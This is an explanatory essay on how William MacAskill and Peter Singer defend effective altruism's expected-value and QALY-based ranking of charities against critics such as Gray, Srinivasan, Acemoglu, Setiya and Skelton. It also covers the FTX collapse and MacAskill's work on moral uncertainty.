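# How William MacAskill and Peter Singer answer critics of effective altruism's quantitative method

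## The method, its two defenders and the main objections

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with given resources, and acting on the findings. It is also a social movement that grew up in the late 2000s around a few people in Oxford and the United States who had started to compare charities by what a donation to each achieves. Many of its members give away a tenth of their income or more. Some have also chosen their careers, stopped eating meat or donated a kidney on the same reasoning. Effective altruists are unusual in ranking ways of doing good by estimates of how much good each does per unit of money or time. This ranking is the quantitative method, and its two best-known defenders are the philosophers Peter Singer and William MacAskill.

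### How the ranking works

Suppose a donor with $100,000 is choosing between two charities (all figures are illustrative). The first treats a disease with a cheap drug, and the money is certain to save 20 lives. The second campaigns for a government ban on a poisonous pesticide. A ban would save 5,000 lives, but the donation has only a 1 in 100 chance of changing the government's decision, and if the campaign fails, it saves nobody.

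To compare the two, effective altruists use expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes.

- Drug: 1 × 20 = 20 lives
- Campaign: (0.01 × 5,000) + (0.99 × 0) = 50 lives

So the drug costs $5,000 per life saved, and the campaign costs $2,000 per expected life saved. A donor who follows the method funds the campaign, knowing that the money will very probably achieve nothing. The case for this choice is clearest over many gifts. If a hundred donors each funded a campaign of this kind, they could expect to save 5,000 lives in total, compared with 2,000 if they all funded the drug.

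The result depends heavily on the 1 in 100 chance of swaying a government, which nobody can test in a trial as they can a drug. If the true chance is 3 in 1,000, the campaign is worth only 15 lives, fewer than the drug would save. The calculation also counts only lives, so it leaves out who the 20 people are and whether the donor owes them anything. And a large enough prize can make up for any probability, however small. For example, a one in a million chance of saving a billion people is worth 1,000 lives, far more than either charity.

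### Singer's argument from the pond

Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence and Morality* (1972) before anyone was ranking charities. The paper discusses East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into destitute refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, while its share of the cost of developing the Concorde airliner already exceeded £275 million.

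The argument has two premises. The first is that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. The second is that if we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. Singer counted three things as such a sacrifice: causing something comparably bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a comparable good. He also offered a weaker version of the second premise, under which we ought to prevent something only if it is *very* bad and we would give up nothing morally significant. He thought the weaker version was enough to establish a duty to help in Bengal. It also covers his famous example, in which someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are a trivial loss compared with a child's death.

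Hardly anyone disputes that we should save the drowning child in Singer's pond example. The objections start with his principle's disregard for distance, which gives a stranger in Bengal the same claim to help as a neighbour's child ten yards away. Singer bases this on impartiality, which means counting everyone's wellbeing equally, whoever and wherever they are. He concedes that people once had a practical reason to help those nearby, since they could judge local needs better, but he thinks modern transport and relief organizations have largely removed that reason.

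Singer also argues that it doesn't matter how many others could help. He considers a donor who reasons that if everyone in similar circumstances gave £5, the refugees would have enough, so he owes only £5. Singer replies that this would follow if everyone else did give £5, but they don't, so each further pound the donor gives still prevents suffering.

Singer concludes that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that it is wrong to spend the money on new clothes to look well dressed. The stronger version of his principle requires people to give up to the point of marginal utility, where giving more would hurt the giver as much as it helped the recipient.

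All this is a case for giving, with rather little guidance on where to give. Jennifer Rubenstein (2016), in *The Lessons of Effective Altruism*, a review of Singer's and MacAskill's books, points out how far Singer's position on that question had moved by 2015. In 1972 he urged readers to give to disaster relief, but in *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015) he supports the view that individuals should generally not fund relief for high-profile disasters, because other work does more good.

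In part of the later book, Singer profiles people who live by the ideal in its title. They live modestly and give away a large share of what they earn, and some take well-paid jobs in order to give more. Singer reports that he and his wife were giving about a third of their income and aiming for half, which he admits is nowhere near the point of marginal utility. He wants reason rather than empathy to guide giving. He cites a study in which people who saw a photograph of one sick child gave more than people who saw eight children whom the same sum would save, a result he calls absurd.

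Singer also holds that the question of which cause is best has an objective answer. In his 2015 review of Singer's book in The New York Review of Books, John Gray quotes a calculation comparing a donation to a museum with one to cure blindness. A new museum wing costs $50 million and a million people a year will enjoy it for fifty years, so a donor of $100,000 can claim credit for 100,000 better museum visits. If curing a person of blindness costs $100, the same gift would give 1,000 people their sight. Singer has no doubt that curing blindness is the better use of the money.

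Singer is openly a utilitarian, which means he believes we should always do what produces the greatest total wellbeing. For most of his career, he thought wellbeing consisted of having one's preferences satisfied. The podcast The One You Feed notes that he has since announced he is a hedonistic utilitarian, meaning he now judges wellbeing by pleasure and suffering.

### MacAskill and the price of a life

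MacAskill came to the subject as a graduate student at Oxford. He and another student, Toby Ord, pledged to give away most of their future earnings, in MacAskill's case everything above £20,000 a year. In 2009, inspired by Singer's essay, they set up Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income. In 2011 MacAskill set up 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, so he has been an organizer of the movement as well as its theorist. Both organizations are legally part of the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford.

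William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* (2015) explains how to apply the method. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan described how it works in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), her review of the book for the *London Review of Books*. Benefits are measured in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health. A year with untreated AIDS counts as 0.5, a year with AIDS on antiretroviral drugs as 0.9, and a year of blindness as 0.4. If the drugs improve five years of a patient's life and add five more, the gain is (0.4 × 5) + (0.9 × 5), or 6.5 QALYs. Curing a blind 20-year-old who will live to 70 yields 0.6 × 50, or 30 QALYs, so by this measure a donor who can do only one should cure the blindness.

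MacAskill then adjusts the count in two ways. He looks at the margin, meaning the difference that one more doctor or one more pound makes, which can be far smaller than the average. A doctor in a very poor country adds about a hundred times as much as one in Britain, on his estimate, because Britain already has so many. He also asks what would have happened anyway. A doctor who saves 300 lives over a career in a poor country has taken a post that someone else would probably have filled, and most of those lives were going to be saved. A financier who gives $50,000 a year for forty years to a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria, at $3,400 per life, can expect to save about 580 people who would otherwise have died. (80,000 Hours later backed away from the claim that someone else would have taken the job anyway, and MacAskill stopped recommending the parts of banking that he thinks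 do direct harm.)

Much of the argument depends on how widely charities differ in what they achieve with the same money. Rubenstein cites an example from the book in which $50,000 will either train and provide one guide dog for a blind American or pay for operations to prevent blindness from trachoma, an eye infection, in 500 people in a poor country. When the difference is that large, rough measurements are enough. MacAskill applied the same reasoning to his own giving after he visited a hospital in Addis Ababa for women with fistula, a childbirth injury, and hugged some of the patients. He still decided against giving to the foundation that supports the hospital, because he could help people more elsewhere and it was "arbitrary" that he had met these women and not others.

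### The Boston Review forum

The first large public exchange over these ideas came in the summer of 2015. Stanford University had hosted Singer for a public event and a conference that April, and several scholars from its philanthropy centre then wrote for a special feature in *Boston Review*, according to Stanford PACS's *PACS scholars on effective altruism* (2015). The magazine ran an opening essay by Singer, eleven responses and a closing reply in which he defended the movement's record on politics and measurement. HistPhil's *In The Boston Review* lists among the respondents the economists Daron Acemoglu and Angus Deaton, the political theorists Iason Gabriel, Rob Reich and Rubenstein, and the journalist Larissa MacFarquhar.

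Singer (2015) opened his essay with a former Princeton student who had gone to Wall Street instead of graduate school to have more to give. He then distinguished two standards. A "minimally acceptable" ethical life uses a substantial part of one's spare resources to make the world better, while a fully ethical life does the most good one can. In *The Slippery Utilitarian*, a blog post from the time, Ben Kuhn thought the responses were perhaps the most thorough criticism effective altruism had received. Gray and Srinivasan, both important critics, did not take part but made their cases in book reviews that year. The most serious dispute about the far future came later.

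### Utilitarianism under another name

Gray complains that Singer presents a disputed moral theory as plain rationality. Most people, he writes, live ethically by keeping to rules of right conduct, looking after those they are responsible for, and refusing to do certain things whatever the result. They may reason hard when these demands conflict, but they are not trying to maximize anything. Gray thinks Singer needs to explain why they should, and that the book leaves the claim "hanging in midair". Its one extended defence relies on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought it self-evident that a rational being should aim at the good of all. But Sidgwick found it equally self-evident that a person may reasonably put their own good first, and he eventually admitted that he could not reconcile the two. Gray objects that Singer cites the first principle without mentioning this conflict.

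Singer himself raises the hardest case, that of a guard at Auschwitz who rightly believes that if he refuses to serve, someone perhaps more brutal will replace him. Singer concludes that strict utilitarians have to accept that at least some of the guards were not acting wrongly. Gray argues that people who would refuse the post have made no mistake in reasoning. They are declining to take part in something they believe to be wrong in itself, and if utilitarian ethics requires them to give up that belief, he says, "so much the worse for utilitarianism". He also draws on the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that a person whose overriding goal is universal benevolence becomes alienated from his or her own convictions. Gray says effective altruists are bound to see their lives as means to the greatest good.

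The priest and philosopher Giles Fraser (2017), in *It’s called effective altruism*, similarly argues that the movement's utilitarian foundations leave too little room for individual rights and for what people owe their own families. Such rights are side constraints, moral limits on what anyone may do to bring about good results. Fraser also objects to using a common unit, which he says, in a line that Giving Compass quotes, "forces all human need to express itself on a single comparable scale". He imagines a rescuer who can save either a child or a bag of cash that would pay to save several children elsewhere, and claims that an effective altruist has to save the cash. When Fraser debated MacAskill, the organizers at Intelligence Squared illustrated the objection by asking whether one should spend the evening consoling a bereaved friend or earning money to give away.

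This argument works only if it is true both that the quantitative method commits its users to utilitarianism and that utilitarianism is mistaken. Gray spends nearly all his effort on the second claim. Because his target was Singer, he could more or less assume the first.

### What the sums leave out

In the pesticide example, the result depended entirely on a guess. Several critics doubt that effective altruists will make such guesses when they have a clear trial result to use instead. Acemoglu asks how the value of a dollar given to the human rights group Amnesty International compares with that of a dollar given to a charity that provides vaccines or textbooks. Any answer involves a value judgement, such as how much more it matters to save a one-year-old than to send a six-year-old to school. A harder problem is that economic development, the best way to lift millions of people out of poverty,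 may well depend on political institutions. To rank charities properly, one would therefore have to know how each affects development, which Acemoglu calls "essentially impossible". A group like Amnesty could be doing more good than any clinic without this ever appearing in the figures.

He also worries that charities can do political harm. When outsiders provide the health care that people expect from their government, citizens have less reason to trust or monitor the state, and that relationship is already strained in countries such as Pakistan, Nigeria or Haiti. Deaton writes more bluntly, "It is an illusion that lives can be bought like cars." He argues that randomized experiments capture immediate effects but miss the wider ones. He accuses Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, of winning foreign support for oppressive rule in exchange for providing health care to mothers and children.

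Srinivasan considers the omission nearly central to the project. She argues that MacAskill does not address what she considers the deep sources of misery, among them debt, war, imperialism and the exploitation of labour, and that effective altruism makes no attempt to understand power "except to better align itself with it". She grants that the method can in principle recommend politics. MacAskill once calculated for an Oxford student that running for Parliament had an expected value of £8 million. He started from the 1 in 30 chance that politically ambitious students on her course had historically had of becoming an MP. But Srinivasan asks what the figure would be for an anti-capitalist revolutionary, since calculating it would mean putting a value and a probability on a world nobody would recognize. She argues that as the numbers become less certain, the calculation becomes less useful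 and effective altruists rely more on common sense, like everybody else.

Gabriel's version of the objection would apply even if effective altruists could measure wellbeing perfectly, because their method does not count fairness. He says they look for the greatest total gain in wellbeing and do not care who receives it. The worst-off people in a poor country are often illiterate, disabled or far from any road, which makes them expensive to help. A donor who maximizes the total will tend to pass them over for people who are easier to reach, and Gabriel calls the result "systematic neglect of those most in need".

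### Trillions of people who do not exist yet

The last objection is that the method lets tiny probabilities of enormous value outweigh large and likely benefits, which philosophers call fanaticism. Srinivasan anticipated this problem in 2015. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had estimated that 10⁵² people might live in the future if humanity spreads through space and learns to run minds on computers. If that figure has a 1 per cent chance of being right, and a donor can cut the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, the expected gain is still about 10³⁰ lives, far more than any bed-net charity could save.

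In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill made the far future his main subject. He starts from the mild premises that future people count, that there could be a lot of them, and that we can make their lives go better. He also defends strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. In *The New Moral Mathematics*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya (2022) tests this outlook with much more modest numbers than Bostrom's. If humanity lasts another million years at a tenth of its present population, 8 trillion more people will live. Cutting the risk of early extinction by 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million, is worth 8 million lives in expectation. On this reckoning, someone who had to choose between cutting the risk by that much and saving a million people today should cut the risk, "allowing a million people to die". A strict utilitarian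 would have to go further and kill the million, if killing them were necessary to cut the risk and had no other bad effects.

Setiya does not attribute that second conclusion to effective altruists. He says that they need not be utilitarians and that their altruism respects the rights of others. This makes his objection harder to answer than Gray's, because a rule against killing does not protect the million people whom the donor only leaves to die. Those people lose out in decisions about whom to help, which effective altruists do make by calculation.

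Setiya's own objection is to the value MacAskill places on there being more people at all. He argues that the book's moral revolution rests on "contentious, counterintuitive claims" in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. City Journal highlights one of the intuitions Setiya appeals to, that a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of humanity would be almost as bad as one that killed everybody. Longtermists count the second as worse by trillions of lives, nearly all of them the lives of people who would never be born.

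## The reply that effective altruism is not utilitarianism

MacAskill denies that the quantitative method commits its users to utilitarianism, although Gray had more or less assumed that it does. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), MacAskill names Gray and Fraser among the critics who equate effective altruism with utilitarianism, and tries to settle the matter by defining effective altruism precisely.

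MacAskill divides effective altruism into a research part and a practical part, and provisionally takes "good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. He compares defining effective altruism to engineering, because he wants to design a concept that fits what effective altruists already do and that people with many different moral views can use, rather than to discover a truth about morality.

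### A project without an "ought"

MacAskill lists four features of the definition. It is maximizing, meaning that a person tries to do as much good as possible with whatever resources they have set aside for the purpose, but it leaves open how much to set aside. It is science-aligned in a broad sense that includes theoretical models and rigorous argument as well as data, since no trial could measure the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries. It is tentatively impartial and welfarist. Finally, it is non-normative, which matters most for his reply to Gray. He defines effective altruism as something people do, and a person can do it without believing that anyone ought to. Here MacAskill departs from Singer, who began his *Boston Review* essay with the claim that we should do the most good we can.

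In 2015 MacAskill asked other leaders of the movement whether its definition should include a duty to sacrifice. Eighty per cent said no and 12.5 per cent said yes. Seventy per cent wanted the definition to be entirely non-normative, and 20 per cent did not. There was also a practical reason to leave duty out, because Giving What We Can had presented its pledge both as an obligation and as an opportunity and found that "opportunity" worked much better. Ordinary members were more comfortable with the language of duty. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 of them, 56.5 per cent thought of effective altruism more as an obligation and 37.7 per cent more as an opportunity.

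MacAskill contrasts effective altruism with utilitarianism in three ways. Utilitarians believe that people must always sacrifice their own interests when others would gain more, while effective altruism includes no view about how much anyone owes. Utilitarians also believe that one ought to do the most good whatever the means, and effective altruists have a strong norm against reasoning that way. Finally, utilitarians equate the good with the sum of wellbeing, which an effective altruist can reject. In the encyclopedia entry *Effective Altruism*, Pummer and MacAskill (2019) call it a "category mistake" to equate effective altruism with utilitarianism, because utilitarianism is a theory about which acts are right and effective altruism is a project.

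Pummer and MacAskill also see a gap in this defence, because always trying to do the most good might involve lying, stealing or neglecting one's family. They could reply that nobody has to pursue the project all the time, but they admit that this isn't wholly satisfactory, because a perfect effective altruist, who did pursue it all the time, might still do those things. They therefore add to the definition that effective altruists try to do the most good "without violating constraints".

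If there is a side constraint against serving in a death camp, that clause stops Singer's Auschwitz guard from defending himself as an effective altruist. But the clause doesn't specify which constraints exist. A strict utilitarian thinks there are none, so has no reason to think the clause rules anything out.

### Whose good, and what kind

MacAskill uses "impartial and welfarist" to mean that two outcomes are equally good if they contain exactly the same people and differ only in who has which level of wellbeing. This is called an anonymity condition because people's identities make no difference to the comparison. In Pummer and MacAskill's example, an outcome in which Anya has 1 unit of wellbeing, Basilio has 10 and Chloe has 100 is just as good as one in which Chloe has 1, Anya has 10 and Basilio has 100.

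Someone who accepts the condition cannot count a compatriot's wellbeing for more than a foreigner's, or think it better in itself for kind people to be happy than for cruel people to be. The condition also implies that two outcomes are equally good if everyone has the same wellbeing in both, even if a rainforest survives in only one of them.

It does allow extra weight for the worse off. An effective altruist may hold that one more unit for Anya, who has 1, matters more than one more for Basilio, who has 10, so long as the same would be true if they changed places. This partly answers Gabriel's complaint that effective altruists look only for the greatest total, since the definition doesn't require them to. But the QALY calculation in *Doing Good Better* gives the worst off no extra weight, so his complaint still holds against rankings made that way. The condition also doesn't apply when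 two outcomes contain different people, so it doesn't help settle the dispute over population ethics that Setiya raised.

Including impartial welfarism had the least support of the choices MacAskill put to the leaders, with 52.5 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. He says that the definition excludes views on which biodiversity or art has value in itself, but later says that effective altruism is compatible with valuing such things. Pummer and MacAskill explain how both can be true. Someone who values rainforests for their own sake can take up effective altruism as one project and saving rainforests as another. This doesn't meet the objection of a critic of the ranking, because the rainforest still counts for nothing in it.

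MacAskill's better defence is that the welfarism is tentative. He thinks the opportunities to improve people's lives are now so large that the best ways of promoting wellbeing are roughly the best ways of doing good overall. He says effective altruists would change the definition if they became convinced otherwise. His claim about wellbeing is plausible for someone who gives art a little weight beside a child's life, but much less so for someone who thinks the mass extinction of species is among the worst things now happening.

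### What members believe and what they do

MacAskill reports in a footnote that when the 2017 survey asked members which moral philosophy they leaned towards, 52.8 per cent chose utilitarianism and 12.6 per cent chose some other form of consequentialism, the family of views that judge acts by their outcomes. Only 3.9 per cent chose deontology, which judges acts by duties and rights, and 5.2 per cent chose virtue ethics. The remaining 25.5 per cent had no opinion or didn't know the terms. So about 88 per cent of those who picked a view picked a consequentialist one. The respondents were volunteers, and MacAskill isn't sure how well they understood the question. Even so, the figures help to explain why critics confuse the movement with the theory. They don't refute his claim that the two are different, since most members of a movement can hold a theory without the movement being committed to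 it.

A definition may not answer critics who object to what effective altruists do. Benjamin Todd, then the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, complained in the podcast *Benjamin Todd on the core of effective altruism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) that nearly all published critiques attack giving to well-tested health charities, which is only one way of doing good, and miss the underlying concept. MacAskill makes the same distinction when critics say that effective altruists neglect particular kinds of systemic change. He calls this disagreement an "in-house dispute".

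But Todd also thought the movement had explained itself badly, and he wanted a claim that people could dispute. He proposed that anyone who wants to contribute to the common good is making a mistake if they don't pursue effective altruism. His reasons are that some actions do far more good than others, that we can find some of the best with reasonable effort, and that they aren't the ones people usually choose. This brings back an "ought", though only for people who already want to help. Todd also had a doubt about the claim. If other sensible people have different priorities, humility is a reason to average everyone's views, which leads almost back to common sense. His colleague Robert Wiblin says in his introduction to the episode that it leaves out "the many (potentially good) objections to EA in practice".

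In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2023) describes the philosophy behind the movement as "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". He deliberately sets aside whether critics describe actual effective altruists accurately, which he regards as a question for sociology. He argues that what matters to someone deciding how to live is whether some version of the project is worth pursuing. That is a reasonable question, but many critics are asking a different one. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, Alice Crary is willing to set aside whether one can be an effective altruist without being a consequentialist. She criticizes the worldview behind what effective altruists have written and the institutions they have built, and defining effective altruism differently would not answer that criticism.

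In *Welfarist, Maximizing Consequentialism* (2025), Ozy Brennan, an effective altruist, accepts that effective altruism isn't utilitarianism and notes that neither MacAskill nor Ord identifies as a utilitarian. But Brennan classes it as a form of consequentialism, meaning that the main test of an action is its effect on the world. Brennan says most effective altruists believe it would be wrong to murder innocent people even for a good result. This belief rarely affects their decisions, Brennan argues, because the charity evaluator GiveWell has never had to consider a charity that murders people.

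Brennan's description seems right, and it limits what MacAskill's reply can achieve. Gray and Fraser object to maximizing, and to putting every human need on one scale. Effective altruists who aren't utilitarians still do both whenever they rank charities. In Fraser's case of the child and the bag of cash, MacAskill can say that effective altruism doesn't oblige anyone to save the cash, but saving it still does more good according to the quantitative method.

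### Ends and means after FTX

The question of constraints became a practical one in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid reports that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had diverted billions of dollars of customers' money. He was the most successful example of someone earning money in order to give it away. MacAskill had introduced him to effective altruism and was an unpaid adviser to FTX's charitable Future Fund.

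MacAskill responded within days on Twitter, in a thread he reposted as *A personal statement on FTX* (2022). He wrote that if there had been fraud, those involved had "entirely abandoned" the community's principles, and that a clear-thinking effective altruist "should strongly oppose" the idea that the ends justify the means. He attached passages from *What We Owe the Future* to show that he had said so before. According to The New Republic, he argues in the book that the ends don't always justify the means, even when they might in theory save billions of future lives. The magazine objected that he had avoided the more basic question of whether anyone can make a billion dollars without doing harm.

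Singer argued almost the opposite. In *Has the FTX Debacle Discredited Effective Altruism?* (2022), published by Common Dreams, he wrote that the end sometimes does justify the means, and that even non-utilitarians can hardly deny it. Immanuel Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer looking for his victim, but we honour people who lied to the Gestapo to protect Jews. Singer's other example is the Black educator Booker T. Washington, who let white donors believe that his institute in Alabama taught only trades, farming and domestic service, when some of its students were reading philosophy and politics. Singer thinks this deception was justified because the students would otherwise have had no such education.

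Singer called Bankman-Fried's alleged deception "unnecessary and unjustified". He argued that dishonesty is inherently risky, and that the risk fell on the causes Bankman-Fried meant to support and on the effective altruism movement, as well as on Bankman-Fried's own fortune and freedom. Singer therefore appealed to the likely consequences, whereas MacAskill appealed to something like a side constraint. Singer was answering the charge that utilitarianism will always end up justifying wicked means, which the columnist Ross Douthat had described without endorsing. He gives good reasons to think that utilitarianism didn't justify the means in this case. But he would find it harder to condemn a fraud that was very unlikely to be discovered and that paid for much more good.

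By 2024 MacAskill was using Singer's kind of argument too. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) says that even on purely utilitarian grounds, people should be extremely sceptical of any reasoning that takes them far from common-sense moral norms. He adds that utilitarianism is only one plausible view among many, and that nobody should be at all confident in it. He also admits that he had treated the belief that only wellbeing matters as outsiders' confusion about effective altruism, and had made his answer to it "an afterthought". He says he will now present effective altruism as one part of morality. This is a significant concession, because the constraint clause does little good if newcomers hear mostly about maximizing.

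### Singer's utilitarianism and Skelton's objections

Singer doesn't ask other effective altruists to share his theory. In *The ethical principles of effective altruism*, a study of Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do*, Skelton (2016) notes that Singer allows them to reach the same conclusions from other principles. But Singer clearly favours two of Sidgwick's principles: that we should aim at the good of all, and that no individual's good matters more than another's from the point of view of the universe. Skelton doubts that these are the right principles for effective altruists, or that they explain how effective altruists live.

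Skelton first thinks it might be unfair always to pass over the people who are worst off, even when helping others would do slightly more good in total. For example, one charity might repair a thousand fistulas and do slightly more good than another that would save a smaller number of people from starving. He also sees nothing wrong with choosing a slightly less effective charity because one has a connection with it. MacAskill had called his own link with the fistula patients arbitrary, but Skelton replies that all close relationships are arbitrary in that sense, and we still give them some weight. Singer gives to Oxfam, which isn't among the charities ranked highest for effectiveness.

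Chappell answers critics who say effective altruists abandon people who are hard to help. If Oxfam teaches 100 children in South Sudan when it could have taught 1,000 in Bangladesh for the same money, it abandons 900 more children than it needed to. This answer is convincing when the gap is tenfold, but Skelton was writing about charities that are nearly equal in cost-effectiveness, and his objection still holds for those.

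Skelton's other objection is that Sidgwick's principles, as Singer reads them, demand too much, because they require people to give to the point of marginal utility. Elsewhere Singer has asked for far less, proposing 10 per cent of income in *Practical Ethics* and, in *The Life You Can Save*, a sliding scale that begins at 1 per cent for people earning under $105,000. The effective altruists he admires do not live by the stricter standard either. One of them was learning a language, practising the guitar and translating Plato's *Cratylus*. Skelton thinks that such people balance beneficence against prudence, or concern for one's own life, and give until giving more would make their lives less satisfying or meaningful. He considers this a better ideal than Singer's, and one likely to attract more people.

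In *The most good you can do*, a journal article with the same title as his book, Singer (2016) answers the charge of demandingness with Sidgwick's distinction between what a person ought to do and what we should praise or blame them for. A utilitarian judges praise and blame by their effects, like any other acts. If blaming people who give a tenth would make them give up, while praise would encourage them and others, we should praise them, even though they ought to give more.

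The distinction makes Singer's books consistent with each other, since the lower figures can be standards for praise and blame. But someone who gives a tenth is still doing less than they ought, and Skelton's point was that the people Singer admires don't seem to believe this about themselves.

Singer answers Skelton's alternative with an argument from *The Point of View of the Universe*, which he wrote with the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. They hold that all reasons for action are impartial, so nobody has a separate reason to favour their own interests. Part of their case is evolutionary, and they defend it against critics in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek 2016). Creatures that looked after themselves left more descendants, so we would feel that we had special reason to look after ourselves whether or not that was true. Making sacrifices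 to help strangers usually means leaving fewer descendants. Evolution therefore can't easily explain why universal benevolence seems right to us, and they conclude that we more probably grasp it by reason.

This is also Singer's answer to the conflict between self-interest and benevolence that Gray accused him of leaving out. The philosopher Roger Crisp objects that evolution should favour concern for relatives, and that egoism and universal benevolence both extend that concern. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that egoism is closer to it, because serving one's own interests normally helps one's genes survive. They call their argument persuasive but "not decisive".

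### Being unsure which theory is right

Effective altruists who say they are open-minded about ethics may mean several things. MacAskill's tentative welfarism is a working assumption, which a group can adopt to get on with its research even if none of its members has doubts about ethics. Singer's acceptance of effective altruists who aren't utilitarians is tolerance, and a tolerant movement could consist entirely of people who are certain of their own theories. Moral uncertainty concerns one person's beliefs. Someone might think, for instance, that utilitarianism is 60 per cent likely to be true and a theory of individual rights 40 per cent likely, and still have to decide what to do.

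In their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose that such a person maximize expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. The person multiplies each option's choiceworthiness on each theory by the probability of that theory, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. This is the expected value calculation with moral theories in place of outcomes.

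Suppose a trader can secretly take $1 million from his customers and give it to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000, or 200 lives. Nobody will find out, and the customers can easily afford the loss. Suppose also that taking the money has a value of +200 if utilitarianism is true and −1,000 if the theory of rights is true, and that not taking it has a value of 0 under either theory.

- Take the money: (0.6 × 200) + (0.4 × −1,000) = −280
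- Leave it: 0

MacAskill argues that moral uncertainty gives people reason to respect common-sense prohibitions, so the trader should leave the money even though he thinks utilitarianism is probably true. In a footnote to his 2024 reflections, MacAskill says the rule leads, very roughly, to "consequentialism-plus-side-constraints", with a heavy emphasis on the long-run future, which he believes non-utilitarians should care about too.

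In this example, however, the rule lets a large enough benefit outweigh the prohibition on theft. If the same money could save 700 lives, taking it would score 420 − 400, or +20, and the trader should steal. He could make the prohibition absolute by giving theft a value of minus infinity. But then even a one-in-a-million chance that the theory of rights was true would forbid theft whatever the stakes.

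The −1,000 also needs a justification. A theory of rights may imply that theft is twice as bad as breaking a promise, but it does not determine how bad theft is compared with the value utilitarianism gives to saving a life. If the figure were −100, taking the money would score 120 − 40, or +80. The score is positive only if the figure is less severe than −300, and the trader cannot work out from either theory whether it is.

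MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that such comparisons are sometimes possible. Where they aren't, the three propose rescaling the theories so that each one's values have the same variance before weighing them. If the trader does this over his two options alone, the difference in value between taking the money and leaving it becomes the same size on both theories. He then follows the more probable theory and takes the money. So moral uncertainty supports a ban on fraud only if one has already judged that fraud would be very bad according to the less probable theory.

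Singer and de Lazari-Radek deal with doubt differently from MacAskill in their reply to critics. They grant that their case against egoism isn't decisive, but they side with the impartial standpoint because they think it is more likely to be rational than the partial one. Someone who followed MacAskill's rule would have to keep the less likely view in the calculation, and so would give some extra weight to their own interests, which is close to what Skelton recommended.

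## The reply that hard-to-measure work counts too

Acemoglu, Deaton and Srinivasan all suspected effective altruists of passing over political work because nobody can measure it in a trial. Singer and MacAskill give much the same reply:

1. Effective altruists don't need a randomized trial. They need the best estimate they can get of how much good an option does.
2. A political reform has an expected value, even if nobody can estimate it precisely.
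3. Donors can compare that value with the expected value of bed nets or vaccines.
4. If the reform has the higher value, effective altruists will switch to it.

If a critic shows that some reform does more good than bed nets, effective altruists have a reason to fund it, so the critic has not refuted them. The donor who chose the pesticide campaign over the drug followed the same reasoning.

### Two versions of the reply

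In his closing reply in *Boston Review*, Singer admits that trials can't assess large-scale reform and that advocacy for the poor is hard to assess by any method. He gives the same answer to the entrepreneur Leila Janah, who recommended fair trade and businesses that pay a living wage, and to Rubenstein, who expected progress to depend on activists in poor countries once the cheapest health gains had run out. He also defends treating the symptoms of poverty, because sometimes we don't know its root causes or can't change them. Relief is then the best anyone can do, and it still saves people's lives and sight.

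Singer went further in a 2018 column for The Japan Times. Fifteen economists, including Deaton and Joseph Stiglitz, had complained in The Guardian that a craze for "aid effectiveness" leads people to ignore the root causes of poverty. Singer replied that his charity, The Life You Can Save, recommends proven programmes because donors will probably do more good by helping individuals than by "aspiring to eliminate the root causes".

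MacAskill thinks it matters more that effective altruists already do political work. By 2019 they had funded groups that campaign for freer migration and for approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. The Centre for Effective Altruism had advised the World Bank and the British prime minister's office. Animal welfare groups had persuaded large retailers and fast-food chains to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. He adds that systemic change also includes scientific research, plant-based meat and all work on preventing human extinction, if it means any one-off investment with a long-lasting benefit. That broader definition makes his claim easier to prove but less relevant, since Srinivasan was asking about debt, war and exploited labour.

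MacAskill accepts that effective altruists may be missing something, such as a campaign for an international law against buying natural resources from dictatorships. He regards disagreement over such a campaign as a dispute among people who share the method. He also suggests that effective altruists may be right to leave the campaign alone, because its chance of success is "astronomically low" and any benefit would come decades from now, when extreme poverty will probably be much less common. Both reasons are relevant, but he puts no figure on either, and a tiny chance of success isn't enough to dismiss a campaign if the gain would be large enough. Lechterman, in *Being Good in a World of Uncertainty*, finds it striking that effective altruists readily tackle the risks from artificial intelligence and asteroids but are "so leery of thinking boldly about poverty".

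### Kuhn's "slippery utilitarian"

Kuhn called Singer's reply the move of a "slippery utilitarian". He agreed that nobody can refute the principle of improving the world as effectively as possible by pointing to a better strategy. But effective altruism is also a group of people who have largely agreed on what the principle implies, and they may have got that wrong. The critics complained that the group had not adopted some promising strategies. Singer answered that it would adopt them if they were promising, but this assumes that the group is good at recognizing promising strategies. Kuhn thought Singer should either explain why the critics' strategies were worse or admit that effective altruists had gone wrong.

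In his 2018 column, Singer at least asserts that the critics' strategies are worse, and MacAskill's list is evidence about what effective altruists do. Luke Muehlhauser had made a similar point in a comment under Kuhn's post, noting that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy already had programmes on criminal justice, macroeconomic policy and immigration. But he added that it lacked the staff to investigate structural approaches to global poverty, which the critics had been asking about.

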